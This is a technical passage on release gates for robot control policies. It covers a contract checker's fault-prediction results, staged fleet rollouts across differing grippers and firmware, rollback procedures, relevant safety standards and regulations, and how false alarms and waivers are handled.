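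The checker predicted 10 of 32 faults (31%) in an older collection and 10 of 16 (62%) in a newer one. The strongest existing kind of check, which compares message types and delivery settings, predicted 2 in the older collection and 3 in the newer one. The samples are small, and the checker's 95% intervals are 18–49% for the older collection and 39–82% for the newer one.

The percentages also depend on which bugs are counted. The older collection contains 221, but Qin and colleagues excluded those that a comparison of interfaces couldn't be expected to find, such as build errors and mistakes inside a single module. The ten predictions are less than 5% of all 221. The exclusions are reasonable for judging the checker, but a team estimating what share of its bugs such a gate would stop should expect something closer to the lower figure.

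The gains were clearest for two groups of faults. In the first, two programs tried to control the same part of the robot. Qin and colleagues reproduced this by sending commands from two programs to one simulated wheeled robot. It moved only 2 to 8 cm in four seconds, compared with 37 to 77 cm when one program controlled it. In the second group, a new version had renamed or removed something that another module still used.

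The people who wrote the contracts knew about the faults, which could have influenced what they wrote. To check for this, Qin and colleagues had an automated agent reconstruct the relevant fields without being told about the faults. The agent confirmed 20 predictions and contradicted three. Qin and colleagues then corrected their results, which reduced the second percentage from 71 to 62. This check makes the remaining predictions more credible, but a second human team has not yet repeated the work.

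The checker accepted all 16 combinations from which Qin and colleagues had removed the conflict. This was an easy test because they had removed exactly what the checker looks for. When they used real repaired versions of six modules, the checker wrongly rejected one. It detected that a function had changed and that another module used it, but not that the developers had already adapted that module to the change. One false alarm in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

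None of this tests the six release gates, and the faults are not specific to learned policies. The prototype also assumes manifests are truthful, so a manifest written from the dance robot's corrupted policy file could have passed every gate.

### A fleet with different calibrations and firmware

The vial-handling fleet in *Physical AI* is due to receive a new policy for opening caps. Because each robot has its own calibration, and some may have different grippers or firmware, a single hash of everything would differ from robot to robot. One solution is to sign the common files once and each robot's calibration separately, and have the robot check both signatures at start-up. The calibration signature should also identify the robot. Otherwise, a calibration copied from another robot would pass the check and give the wrong camera position.

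After the software checks, a small group of robots runs supervised trials while others continue with the old release for comparison. The team sets acceptance criteria in advance for success, sample quality, contact forces, temperature, human interventions and recovery time. The trials also include repeated cycles with warm motors, because a gripper may respond differently once it has heated up.

The team should separate the results by hardware and firmware. Suppose 80 robots have gripper A, 20 have gripper B, and both groups succeed 90% of the time with the old release. If the new release raises A's success rate to 95% but lowers B's to 80%, the fleet's average rises to 92%, even though B now fails twice as often. With separate results, the gate could allow the release for A and block it for B.

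Testing every supported combination of hardware and firmware multiplies the number of trials. Three gripper revisions and two firmware versions make six combinations, and each needs its own evidence. Even after twenty trials without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 14% is still possible at 95% confidence. Dropping support for an old firmware version may take less work than testing it.

The approval should also specify the type of task and the site. *ARC* proposes permits that bind one robot to one type of task at one site. A robot permitted to move goods in a controlled warehouse would need a different permit for a care home, even if its test results were the same. For the vial robots, approval of a release tested on dry caps in one laboratory wouldn't automatically cover wet caps in another.

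If caps begin to slip after the update, the team stops the rollout and takes the affected robots out of the schedule. Each robot holds its load and moves to a safe stopping position where possible. The team then restores the whole earlier configuration, because restoring only the weights would combine the old network with new gains or action scaling. Before a robot returns to work, the team also checks its calibration and runs a physical test. Some firmware can't go back to an earlier version, so the team needs a tested recovery image or a repair procedure before the rollout begins.

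A rollback doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If the robot dispensed a liquid but the confirmation got lost, restarting the task could add a second dose. The robot has to inspect the vial first, and people have to set aside any samples whose contents are uncertain. *Physical AI* presents all this as an illustration, with no results from an actual fleet.

### Standards, law and published practice

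The closest established method is in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Its ways to verify software include a back-to-back test between a model and its code, which is a kind of parity test. The standard doesn't cover humanoids or robot arms, so it is only an analogy for them.

Aviation guidance deals more directly with learned models. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft and asks applicants to verify that conversion and optimization have not harmed the model's properties. This is guidance for aircraft, not a binding rule for robots. SAE and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, have worked on a joint machine learning standard for aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

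The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers many robots. It requires a machine to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to that software. Manufacturers must also keep machines produced in series compliant with the rules. These duties could apply to a learned policy if the robot's safety depends on it. They give manufacturers a reason to keep hashes and signed records, but don't require them to compare the tested and shipped specifications.

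Qin and colleagues cite two further standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEC 61508 for functional safety, as reasons to include permissions and recovery in a contract. Their own evidence for these two parts is weak, because they found no documented fault caused by permissions and the checker predicted none of the recovery faults.

Robot makers have published little about their own release checks, though they may have checks they haven't described. Shehata checks each policy file for corrupted settings, and Menlo runs its unmodified firmware with a simulated robot. zero2robot checks hashes, but only for policies that run in a browser. No robot maker seems to have published how many releases a gate has blocked or how many of those blocks were justified, which would be much more informative.

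### False alarms, waivers and upkeep

Even a low rate of false alarms per entry can block many good releases. Suppose a contract has 30 measured entries, such as delays and camera positions, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a correct robot. If these failures are independent, the gate will wrongly block 26% of correct releases. Engineers may then widen the tolerances until the alarms stop, which could let real errors through.

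A better first response is to measure the failed entry again. If the second measurement is independent and the gate blocks only when both fail, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.3%. A wrong joint order or action scale will fail both times. Settings like these, which people choose rather than measure, should rarely cause false alarms if the comparison allows for rounding.

If a team wants to ship despite a mismatch, it should write a waiver that records the entry, both values, the reason, who approved it and which tests the team repeated with the difference in place. Tying the waiver to the manifest's hash makes it expire with the next release, so nobody can apply it to a different version unnoticed. Permanent differences, such as the bicycle robot's faster PD loop, belong in the contract. Otherwise engineers must approve the same waiver for every release and may stop reading it.

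Writing a contract doesn't have to take long. One of Qin's co-authors, who hadn't helped to design the checker, wrote a manifest for a grasping module in 24 minutes. But this was a single session by a member of the project, and the comparison with a reference manifest checked only whether the main fields were present, not whether all the values were right.

Keeping the contract up to date is probably harder. If a developer adds a filter to the robot's code, someone also has to add a contract entry, a comparison rule and a way to extract the value from both versions. If they forget, the gate will keep passing releases without checking the filter. To reduce this risk, the extraction programs can export every setting the controller uses, and the gate can block any release with a setting that isn't in the contract. This will cause some extra alarms for harmless settings, but an engineer has to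 classify each setting only once.
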